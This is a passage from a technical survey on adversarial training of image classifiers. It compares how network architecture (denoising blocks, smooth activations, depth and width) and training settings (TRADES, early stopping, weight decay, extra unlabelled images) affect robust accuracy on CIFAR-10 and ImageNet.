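Memory is another limit. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from earlier perturbations, needed 18.6 gigabytes, compared with 4.6 for plain FGSM. This is probably because it stores information for every training image. Storing one perturbation for each of the 100,000 images takes 4.9 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and doing the same for 20 million synthetic images of CIFAR-10 size would take about 250 gigabytes. Such methods are therefore hard to combine with the large synthetic datasets used to get the best CIFAR-10 results.

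### Larger networks or more trials?

Wong and colleagues wrote that the computation required for adversarial training had slowed research by making it hard to scale to much larger networks and slow to try out new ideas. Training methods that need less computation could have helped with either problem, but so far they have mostly helped researchers try out ideas on small networks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained 480 models on CIFAR-10 to compare six methods at sixteen perturbation bounds with five seeds each. The original PGD-7 recipe took 83 hours on a WideResNet, so 480 such runs would have taken four and a half years on one GPU. The 63 CIFAR-10 runs in the 2026 benchmark took about 52 GPU hours in total. A single 400-epoch run of WideResNet-70-16 with ten-step TRADES takes about 1,500 GPU hours, although on older GPUs.

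Shafahi and colleagues provide the clearest case of researchers using the savings to train a larger network. They trained three sizes of ResNet on ImageNet with the free method and a bound of 4/255. The times for the two larger free-trained networks are calculated from the researchers' statement that these took 1.7 and 2.4 times as long as ResNet-50.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-100 | Minutes |
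|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | free, m = 4 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 3,016 |
| ResNet-101 | free, m = 4 | 63.3% | 34.3% | about 5,100 |
| ResNet-152 | free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 36.0% | about 7,200 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD-2 | 64.1% | 36.3% | 10,435 |

The free-trained ResNet-152 matched the PGD-trained ResNet-50 in about 30% less training time. But it needs much more computation to classify each image, so the ResNet-50 could still require less computation overall if the classifier is heavily used.

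On CIFAR-10, training WideResNet-70-16 with a single-step attack would take 1.6 times as much computation as training WideResNet-28-10, the next smaller standard network, with a ten-step attack. Going from ten steps to one cuts the computation by a factor of 4.6, but the larger network needs 7.4 times as much arithmetic.

The leading large networks are still trained with the ten-step attack, probably both for accuracy and because a collapse in the second week of a 16-day run wastes far more training time than one in a 12-minute run.

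## Changing the architecture while the training method stays fixed

Researchers measure what an architecture contributes to robustness by training two networks in the same way and changing only the design. Since 2018 they have tested added filtering blocks, smoother activation functions, different divisions of depth and width, and designs found by automatic search. The better designs usually gain 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and up to 9 on ImageNet. The gain depends heavily on the training method. It also depends on how "equal size" is defined, because two networks with the same number of weights can differ by a factor of two in FLOPs.

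### Feature denoising

Xie, Wu and colleagues observed in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) that a perturbation too small to see in the image becomes strong noise in a network's internal channels. They added blocks to the network that filter this noise. The best version replaces the value at each position with a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to positions with similar values. A 1 by 1 convolution then mixes the channels at each position, and the block adds the result to its original input.

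A ResNet-152 with four of these blocks kept 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet under a 10-step attack, compared with the previous best of 27.9%. The same network trained in the same way without the blocks reached 52.5%, so the blocks added 3.2 points. The other 24.6 points of the improvement came from better adversarial training and from using a ResNet instead of the earlier Inception v3. Under a 2,000-step attack, the blocks raised accuracy from 39.2% to 42.6%.

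The blocks also add weights, so Xie, Wu and colleagues trained two controls. One had four extra ordinary residual blocks, and the other had "null" blocks that kept the 1 by 1 convolution but left out the filter. Every filtering version beat both controls under PGD. In a separate test with attacks made without access to the network, the null blocks raised accuracy from 43.1% to 44.1%, while a non-local filter with the same number of weights raised it to 46.2%. The filter itself therefore accounted for about two points of the three-point gain. Filters that used only neighbouring positions did no better than the null blocks in this test.

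With ordinary training, all of these networks scored within about 0.2 points of the plain ResNet-152, so the benefit is specific to adversarial training. But it is not large compared with the gains from changing the training procedure. Xie and Yuille's change to batch normalisation added three points to the same 39.2%. One adversarial run of the plain ResNet-152 took 52 hours on 128 GPUs, more than 6,600 GPU hours, and the paper reports repeated runs only for ordinary training.

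### Smooth activation functions

ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, has a gradient that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that this jump is especially harmful in adversarial training, which uses gradients both to attack the images and to update the weights. They tested the two uses separately. The network kept ReLU in the forward pass, but the backward pass used the gradient of a smooth approximation:

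$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{10}\log\left(1+e^{10x}\right)$$

At inputs of −0.1 and 0.1, this function has gradients of 0.27 and 0.73, where ReLU has 0 and 1.

They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single-step attack and a bound of 4/255, then tested it with 200 steps.

| Activation function | Clean | PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU throughout | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Smooth gradient in the attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
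| Smooth gradient in the weight update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Smooth gradient in both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SmoothReLU in both passes | 69.4% | 40.3% |
| SiLU in both passes | 69.7% | 42.3% |

The first four networks have the same architecture when they classify an image. Their differences of up to 3.9 points come from training alone, so part of the apparent architectural gain comes from easier optimisation.

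SiLU multiplies x by a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. Unlike ReLU, it also responds to negative inputs. SmoothReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, as ReLU does, yet it gained 7.3 points, which suggests that smoothness caused the gain. Another experiment used ELU, which is smooth at one setting and has a kink at zero at others. Sharpening the kink lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. A version of ELU without the kink lost at most half a point over the same range of settings.

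Switching to SiLU helped more than tripling the depth did. A ReLU ResNet-152 reached 39.4%, below the 42.3% of the SiLU ResNet-50. But the gain from SiLU shrank as the network grew, from 9.3 points on ResNet-50 to 6.6 on ResNet-152 and 4.9 on a deeper and wider network that also used larger images.

The results on CIFAR-10 are much less consistent. Xie, Tan and colleagues found that Softplus raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, but SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did significantly worse than ReLU. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues found SiLU best on the same dataset, with a gain of 0.8 points without additional data and 1.13 with it. Adding data changed the ranking of the other functions, and they concluded that ReLU remained a good choice.

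Huang, Lu and colleagues offer a likely explanation in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update. Smooth activation functions worked well only when weight decay excluded the scale and shift values of batch normalisation. Even then, they rarely beat ReLU under a basic training recipe, and SiLU gave a useful gain only under a more advanced one.

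### Whether width helps

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that a wider network can be less robust than a narrower one trained with the same penalty on changes in the output. Many researchers had thought wider networks were more robust because Mądry and colleagues found that a much wider network fits attacked images better. A network is robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and no permitted change alters its prediction. Wu, Chen and colleagues call the second condition perturbation stability. Under the same penalty, wider networks have higher clean accuracy but lower stability, and the loss of stability can outweigh the gain in accuracy.

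They attribute the lower stability to a larger local Lipschitz constant, which means that a wide network's output changes more steeply around a given image. They support this theoretically with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of very wide networks as the training of a linear model.

The original results of Mądry and colleagues fit this account. Under PGD, their simple network kept about 55% of its clean accuracy and the wide one 52%. But larger networks don't always keep a smaller share. When Huang, Lu and colleagues trained networks with TRADES, WideResNet-28-10 kept 61% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack and WideResNet-70-16 kept 62%. The second network is deeper as well as wider, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

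Wu and colleagues' remedy, Width Adjusted Regularization, strengthens the penalty for wider networks, which in TRADES means a larger β. Comparing two widths at the same β can therefore underrate the wider network. Tuning β separately for each width would avoid this but take several adversarial training runs per network. Their method is designed to avoid most of that tuning.

### Less capacity in the last group

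In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked where in a network the capacity should go. They started from WideResNet-34-10, which has three groups of five blocks, and tried all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per group. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and the original loss, then tested it with PGD-20.

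The number of weights did not predict robustness well. Some networks with more than 80 million weights were less robust than others with 20 million, and networks with around 20 million differed in robustness by about six points. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last group. The top network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three groups and half as many weights as the standard design, which ranked 45th.

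Such comparisons take a lot of compute. A forward pass of WideResNet-34-10 takes about 13 GFLOPs, training with PGD-10 takes 23 passes per image, and each run lasted 100 epochs. The grid's 125 runs therefore took about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in total, nearly as many as one 2,000-epoch TRADES run of WideResNet-70-16.

Narrowing the last group worked as well as shortening it. With widening factors of 10, 10 and 4 instead of 10 throughout, the network had 17 million weights and reached about the same robust accuracy as the best network in the grid. Halving all three factors left 4.3 million weights and 54.07% accuracy under PGD-20, while doubling them gave 68 million weights and 55.35%, a gain of only 1.3 points for sixteen times as many weights. Removing the last group entirely, however, lowered accuracy by two points compared with the standard network.

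Huang, Wang and colleagues called the doubled version WRN-34-R and compared it with WideResNet-34-12, which has almost the same number of weights. But a weight in an early group takes more arithmetic than one in the last. By the count of Huang, Lu and colleagues, WRN-34-R needs 38 GFLOPs per forward pass and WideResNet-34-12 only 19. (They count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, so their figures are doubled here.)

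They also retrained both networks three times with TRADES. Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R averaged 53.23% and WideResNet-34-12 averaged 51.97%, a gain of 1.3 points with the same number of weights. WideResNet-46-14, which needs the same 37 GFLOPs as WRN-34-R, averaged 52.63%. The gain at equal FLOPs is therefore only 0.6 points, although WRN-34-R has about half as many weights as WideResNet-46-14.

The theoretical explanation is weaker than the experiments. For a network of n layers, where layer j has h_j units and weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_j, Huang, Wang and colleagues derive the bound

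$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

If the σ_j stay fixed, doubling every width multiplies each factor by √2, so the bound grows quickly. But wider layers normally start training with smaller weights. If σ_j is proportional to 1/√h_j and all layers have equal width, the width cancels out of the bound.

The formula also doesn't explain why the last group matters most. To investigate this, the researchers measured how steeply the output changed under attack. Narrowing the first group reduced the steepness within that group but not for the whole network, while narrowing the last group reduced it for the whole network. They conjecture that the last group matters most because it is closest to the output.

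### Rules from more than 1,200 networks

Huang, Lu and colleagues, a different team despite the shared surname, trained and tested more than 1,200 networks. They studied the residual block's design as well as its depth and width, and repeated their experiments with different seeds.

WideResNets use a basic block of two 3 by 3 convolutions. A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels with a 1 by 1 convolution, applies a 3 by 3 convolution, and restores the channels with another 1 by 1 convolution. The researchers changed the block step by step in a network the size of WideResNet-70-16, keeping the arithmetic between 77 and 79 GFLOPs. Every version put normalisation and activation before each convolution, which had helped the basic block considerably. They tested robustness with a 40-step attack that used a loss from Carlini and Wagner.

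| Block | Weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267M | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck | 265M | 55.07% |
| + channels split into 4 parallel parts | 265M | 55.53% |
| + 8 slices, each passing its output to the next | 262M | 56.94% |
| + residual squeeze-and-excitation | 270M | 57.78% |

Squeeze-and-excitation averages each channel over the image, passes the averages through a small network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting factor between 0 and 1. The standard version lowered robust accuracy by about half a point. Huang, Lu and colleagues suspected that it suppressed or amplified some channels too much, so they added the module's input back to its output. With this change, the module raised robust accuracy by nearly one point on the bottleneck block.

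They trained networks with all 343 combinations of seven depths in three groups, and with all 512 combinations of eight widths. They describe the correlation between size and robustness as not substantial, which is fair for width, where the rank correlation was 0.22, but less so for depth, where it was 0.56. At that correlation, the deeper network was also the more robust in roughly 78% of pairs. The best networks again had a smaller last group.

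From these results they derived a rule for dividing a given number of FLOPs:

- The three groups have blocks in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1.
- Their widening factors are in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1.
- The total number of blocks and the sum of the widening factors are in the ratio 7 : 3.

For the same FLOPs as WideResNet-28-10, which has 4 blocks per group and a widening factor of 10, the rule gives 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. Robustness fell quickly in networks even deeper and narrower than this. The rule reverses Zagoruyko and Komodakis's decision to give up depth for width. It may also make training slower despite the equal FLOPs, because a GPU has to compute 35 blocks one after another instead of 12.

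Combining the new block with the rule gives a family called RobustResNets. The next table compares them with WideResNets under TRADES on CIFAR-10. Each accuracy is an average of three runs, and the FLOPs in each row match to within about 13%.

| GFLOPs | WideResNet | AutoAttack | RobustResNet | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 | 28-10 (37M weights) | 51.66% | A1 (19M) | 54.42% |
| about 20 | 34-12 (67M) | 51.97% | A2 (39M) | 55.49% |
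| about 40 | 46-14 (128M) | 52.63% | A3 (76M) | 55.84% |
| about 78 | 70-16 (267M) | 52.80% | A4 (147M) | 56.29% |

With this training recipe, the new design adds 2.8 to 3.5 points at each size. Going from the smallest WideResNet to the largest adds only 1.1 points and takes more than seven times the arithmetic, so the smallest network with the new design scores higher than the largest WideResNet.

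### Searching for architectures automatically

Architecture search uses a program, rather than a researcher, to propose and test designs. The program usually searches for a cell, a small pattern of connected operations that the network repeats. Even a cell with ten connections and three possible operations for each has 59,049 possible designs.

Fully testing a candidate architecture for robustness requires an adversarial training run. Wong and colleagues' fast recipe took 68.8 minutes to train a small network with PGD-7, so 1,000 candidates would take 48 days on one GPU. With the original PGD-7 recipe on WideResNet-34-10, they would take more than nine years. Search programs commonly avoid separate runs by training one large network that contains all the candidates, which share its weights. The candidates can then be compared with little extra computation, but their ranking may change once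 each has its own full training run.

In *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), Guo, Yang and colleagues searched using seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 only, then transferred the resulting designs, called RobNets, to other datasets. According to the survey *AutoML* (2019), they found that densely connected designs tended to be more robust and that they could predict robustness using the flow of solution procedure (FSP) matrix, which describes how the channels of one layer relate to those of another. A smaller difference between the matrices for clean and attacked images indicates a more robust network. Guo and colleagues used this measure to guide the search when they no longer required cells to be identical, which greatly increased the number of possible designs.

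Later searches also relied on indicators that take less compute. AdvRush favours designs with a smooth loss surface around each image, and RACL estimates the Lipschitz constant. Huang, Lu and colleagues used TRADES to train RobNet, RACL and AdvRush networks at about 10 GFLOPs, the same as WideResNet-28-10. Average accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.48% for RobNet, 51.37% for RACL and 52.90% for AdvRush. The plain WideResNet reached 51.66%, higher than RobNet and RACL, and their own hand-designed network reached 54.42%.

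These searches may have optimised the wrong parts of the design. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the searches mostly optimise the connections inside a cell and leave depth, width and the activation function to the researcher. The results on last-group capacity and activation functions suggest that those choices matter at least as much. A search on CIFAR-10 may also find a design that suits CIFAR-10 in particular.

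### Redesigned ResNets on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues developed their own rules on ImageNet and then applied them to CIFAR. Their rule for depth and width works for any number of groups n:

$$R = \frac{W_1/D_1 + W_2/D_2 + \dots + W_{n-1}/D_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

R is the average ratio of width to depth, D is the number of blocks in a group and W is the number of channels in its 3 by 3 convolutions. The formula leaves out the last group because earlier work had shown that it should be small. ResNet-50 has 3, 4 and 6 blocks with 64, 128 and 256 channels in its first three groups, which gives (21.3 + 32 + 42.7)/3 = 32. Randomly sampled networks did best with R between 7.5 and 13.5, so this rule also favours deep, narrow networks.

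They then changed ResNet-50 in four steps, training each version three times with the fast single-step method. The bound was 4/255.

| Change, added to those above | Weights | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 25.7M | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| New depths and widths | 25.8M | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| Slower shrinking of the image, wider first layer | 25.9M | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2M | 60.22% | 36.43% |
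| SiLU instead of ReLU | 26.2M | 62.02% | 39.65% |

The standard deviations for PGD-10 were at most 0.31 points, so the total gain of nine points is too large to be chance. With multi-step training, the redesign raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14% and ResNet-101's from 39.78% to 46.26%. The redesigned ResNet-50, with 26 million weights, beat a standard wide ResNet with 127 million weights, which reached 42.00%.

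Two features of the comparison may make these gains look larger. Peng and colleagues matched the number of weights, not FLOPs, and a design with only one block in its last group probably needs more arithmetic per weight. ResNet-50 is also an old baseline. In their single-step comparison, RegNetY-8GF, a network designed for ordinary accuracy, kept 40.15% with 39 million weights, while ResNet-101 kept 33.90% with 45 million. Designers of ordinary networks had already found many of the improvements that help here.

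Findings about squeeze-and-excitation are also hard to carry from one set-up to another. Peng and colleagues attribute its failure in the experiments of Huang, Lu and colleagues to the reduction ratio, which sets how small the block's internal network is. Those experiments used the standard block with a ratio of 16. But in Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the block still gained half a point at a ratio of 16, and losses appeared only at 32 and above. The ratio matters, but it can't fully explain the failure. The two teams also used different blocks, network sizes and test attacks.

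### Whether the gains survive other losses and more data

The table below lists accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 before and after a redesign that kept the number of weights roughly constant. The first four rows come from Huang, Wang and colleagues and the rest from Peng and colleagues. MART is a loss that emphasizes images the network misclassifies.

| Standard network | Training | Standard | Redesigned | Gain |
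|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-12 | original loss | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 |
| WideResNet-34-12 | TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 |
| WideResNet-34-12 | MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 |
| WideResNet-34-12 | 500,000 additional images | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | original loss | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | MART | 50.30% | 50.81% | 0.51 |
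| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million synthetic images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | original loss | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

Accuracy rises in every comparison, across losses and data, but the size of the gain varies. Peng and colleagues describe a consistent improvement of one to three points, but three of their seven rows here show about half a point or less. On WideResNet-28-10, changing the loss to TRADES alone raised accuracy by 3.3 points, and the redesign alone raised it by 3.5. Doing both raised it by only 3.7, so the two changes seem to fix much of the same problem.

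The 3.45-point gain with synthetic images is partly due to a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues reported 63.35% for a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs, 1.7 points above the standard network in this comparison. If the other settings match, the redesign accounts for about 1.8 points of the gain. Debenedetti and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce a published architectural gain, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact numbers.

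The advantage of RobustResNets similarly shrinks under stronger training. The largest RobustResNet beat WideResNet-70-16 by 3.5 points with basic TRADES training. With an advanced training recipe and no additional data, it reached 61.10%, only one point above the best published WideResNet-70-16, though it had little more than half as many weights.

The gains carry over to other datasets, where they also vary in size. On CIFAR-100, RobustResNets scored 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than WideResNets with similar FLOPs, and WRN-34-R scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher than WideResNet-34-12. On ImageNet, narrowing the last group of a ResNet-50 and widening the rest to compensate added only 0.7 points under a 10-step attack, while Peng and colleagues' depth and width rule added 3.3 points with the same fast training method.

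Variation between runs is too small to explain the larger differences. The networks compared with RobustResNets had standard deviations of at most 0.29 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a tenth of the typical gain. The smaller gains are harder to separate from the effects of other training choices. For WideResNet-34-12 with the original loss, testing the best saved version instead of the last one raised accuracy by 3.1 points, nearly four times the gain from the redesign.

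The redesigned WideResNet-70-16 set the CIFAR-10 record in 2023, but its lead of 0.38 points is 38 of the 10,000 test images. Wang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.12 points between runs of a smaller network. If the same holds here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, and the lead is a little over twice that. The redesigned network led by 1.39 points under PGD-20, so most of its advantage disappeared under the stronger attack used for the record. Training the standard network for longer and on 50 million synthetic images instead of one million had added 5.7 points, fifteen times as much as the redesign.

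## Changing the training method while the architecture stays fixed

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers raised the AutoAttack accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 from 57.20% to 70.69%. Most of that gain came from more training images and longer runs. New loss functions usually added only one to three points when researchers kept the other training settings the same. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

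### TRADES against PGD training

TRADES, a loss that penalises changes in a network's output under attack, at first looked like a much larger advance. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a WideResNet-34-10, the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues' large network. They tested both networks under a 20-step attack with a bound of 0.031, just below 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
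| PGD, original loss | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With β = 1, TRADES was 2.1 points more accurate under attack and 1.3 points more accurate on clean images. Raising β to 6 increased robust accuracy by another 7.5 points, to 56.61%, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. A 1,000-step attack reduced robust accuracy only to 56.43%, so the original test attack was long enough.

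Zhang and colleagues give an example of why accuracy on unaltered inputs can conflict with accuracy under attack. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the class alternates from one interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows the intervals makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can push every point across a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

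The two WideResNets also differed in how long they had trained. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) collected the settings of published methods. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, while the TRADES program lowered the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped one epoch later. This difference explained much of the gap.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

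Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the original PGD training and tracked the network's accuracy. The learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first drop but fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training images kept falling, so this was robust overfitting. Test accuracy rarely declines like this in ordinary training, so researchers had seen little reason to stop early.

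TRADES also overfits, and when Rice and colleagues reran it, it peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. The 2019 comparison had therefore compared a TRADES network from near its peak with a PGD network from the end of its run. When Rice and colleagues took both networks from near their peaks and used the same attack, PGD training reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. They describe both networks as WideResNet-28-10, but the TRADES paper names WideResNet-34-10, so the sizes may not have matched. They concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the gains claimed for newer algorithms.

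Early stopping also saves computation. Robust accuracy peaked soon after epoch 100 of 200, so stopping there roughly halves the run. Finding the peak requires attacking the network after each epoch, but 1,000 held-out images are enough, and a ten-step attack on them takes less than 2% of the computation of a training epoch. A PreActResNet-18 chosen by its accuracy on such a set reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when the test images were used to choose it.

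Rice and colleagues tried other ways to reduce overfitting on the same small network. Cutout hides a square patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last column averages results over the final five epochs, except in the first row, which gives the result for the network chosen using held-out images.

| Remedy | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
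| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 additional images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the additional images raised the peak by more than half a point. Even with them, accuracy varied so much from epoch to epoch that training still required early stopping.

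Models trained with smoother learning-rate schedules also overfitted, and their peak accuracy was lower than with a single sharp drop in the learning rate. As Rice and colleagues widened a WideResNet, its peak accuracy kept rising, but it still overfitted, and its final accuracy was far below the peak at every width.

### Weight decay and other small settings

PGD training still beat TRADES, even though the TRADES program already stopped early. Pang and colleagues traced this to weight decay, which was 2 × 10⁻⁴ for TRADES and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for Rice and colleagues. The 21 methods that Pang and colleagues surveyed used weight decays of 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁴, runs of 30 to 300 epochs and batches of 32 to 256 images.

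They trained networks for 110 epochs, kept the best version of each and measured these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Network | Loss | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | original | 46.43% | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | not tested | 50.94% | 53.83% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | original | 47.58% | 49.03% | 53.26% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | TRADES | not tested | 51.18% | 54.22% |

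At equal weight decay, TRADES scores 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than the original loss. But on both networks, the original loss with the highest weight decay beats TRADES with the middle value. Rice and colleagues were therefore right that most of the published gain was not due to the loss.

Clean accuracy does not show whether the weight decay is poorly set. On WideResNet-34-10 with the original loss, clean accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 86.1% at all three weight decays, while accuracy under AutoAttack changed by 5.8 points. Changing the weight decay takes no extra arithmetic, whereas doubling the width takes about four times the arithmetic and added at most 1.2 points in this table.

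Some other settings mattered nearly as much. On a ResNet-18, replacing ordinary gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04%. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, added 0.7 to 0.8 points at its best settings. Using batch normalisation's stored averages during the attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points across six architectures and changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

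Pang and colleagues also tested a method that stops the attack early for some images during training. It raised clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.9 to 2.6 points. PGD-10 accuracy fell by less than one point, so a researcher who measured robustness only with PGD-10 could have mistaken the method for an improvement.

### One change at a time

Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 networks for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, which contains the broadest set of controlled comparisons. Their baseline was a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD, the original loss and early stopping. Its robust accuracy averaged 50.80% over ten runs, with a spread of 0.23 points. A second baseline, trained with 500,000 additional images, averaged 58.41%.

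Their test combined the two PGD attacks of AutoAttack with another strong attack, MultiTargeted. On two published networks, its results were within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's, so figures from the two tests are nearly interchangeable.

The table gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, from altering one thing in each baseline.

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With additional images |
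|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of the original loss | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| MART instead of the original loss | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| Weight averaging | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Training bound of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Twice as many epochs | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Gradual (cosine) learning-rate schedule | −3.3 | −0.5 |
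| WideResNet-46-20 instead of 28-10 | +2.4 | +2.7 |

The paper's text reports 0.8 points for SiLU without additional images, but its detailed results show 0.6. Gowal, Qin and colleagues ran each setting other than the baselines only twice and tested the run that did better on held-out images, so differences of half a point are weak evidence.

The larger network gives the biggest gain in the table but needs by far the most computation. WideResNet-46-20 is twice as wide and has seven blocks per group instead of four, so each pass takes about seven times the arithmetic. TRADES and weight averaging together could give about as large a gain on CIFAR-10 alone, with little extra computation. Going from 10 attack steps to 16 increases computation by about 50% and gains half a point.

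A larger network's robustness also depends on how its computation is divided between depth and width. WideResNet-46-15 and WideResNet-28-20 each took about five hours to train on 32 TPU cores, compared with an hour and a half for the baseline. The deeper network was about one point more robust, in line with the later finding that WideResNets are too wide and too shallow.

Weight averaging probably helps by making early stopping easier. With averaged weights, robust accuracy stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less. MART warrants more caution because a WideResNet-70-16 trained with it and the additional images had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under the stronger test.

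The separate gains added up almost completely when Gowal, Qin and colleagues combined TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a batch size of 512 on a WideResNet-34-20. In separate tests, these four changes and the larger network had added a total of 6.1 points. The combined network reached 56.82%, 6.0 points above the baseline. Pang and colleagues found that the gains from their own tricks did not add up as neatly, so researchers can't count on getting the full sum.

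### Additional images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that also supplied the images in CIFAR-10. They used a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled CIFAR-10 images.
2. Use it to label the additional images.
3. Train a new network on both sets with TRADES.

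An ordinary classifier can label the extra training images even if it is badly vulnerable to attacks, because it only labels unaltered images. The network that Carmon and colleagues adversarially trained with these images reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. Using the same images without adversarial training gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness.

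This comparison changed the network as well as the data, from WideResNet-34-10 to WideResNet-28-10. Gowal, Qin and colleagues used WideResNet-28-10 both with and without the additional images. The images raised accuracy from 51.91% to 59.45% with TRADES, and from 50.80% to 58.41% with the original loss. The runs with additional images also used larger batches and processed 20 million images instead of 10 million. But either change slightly lowered accuracy when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so nearly all of the gain must come from the new images.

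Label accuracy matters little. Carmon and colleagues had the true labels for 531,000 extra SVHN images, and using them instead of predicted labels added at most one point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

The choice of images matters more. Gowal, Qin and colleagues selected their own images from the same collection by ranking them with a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The final drop of 0.23 points is within the variation between runs, so the second half-million images, which resembled CIFAR-10 less, probably added nothing, although Gowal, Qin and colleagues call that increase harmful. Filling 70% of each batch with additional images, instead of 50%, raised accuracy by about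 one point.

### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues offered an explanation in 2018 with a simple model, which Carmon and colleagues restate and extend. An input has d values and belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z$$

The vector μ is the centre of the positive class, and its entries have a typical size of 1. The entries of z are independent standard normal noise. The noise level σ is set by σ² = √(dn₀), so that about n₀ examples are enough to learn a classifier with some clean accuracy.

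A simple classifier multiplies each of n training examples by its label and averages the results:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

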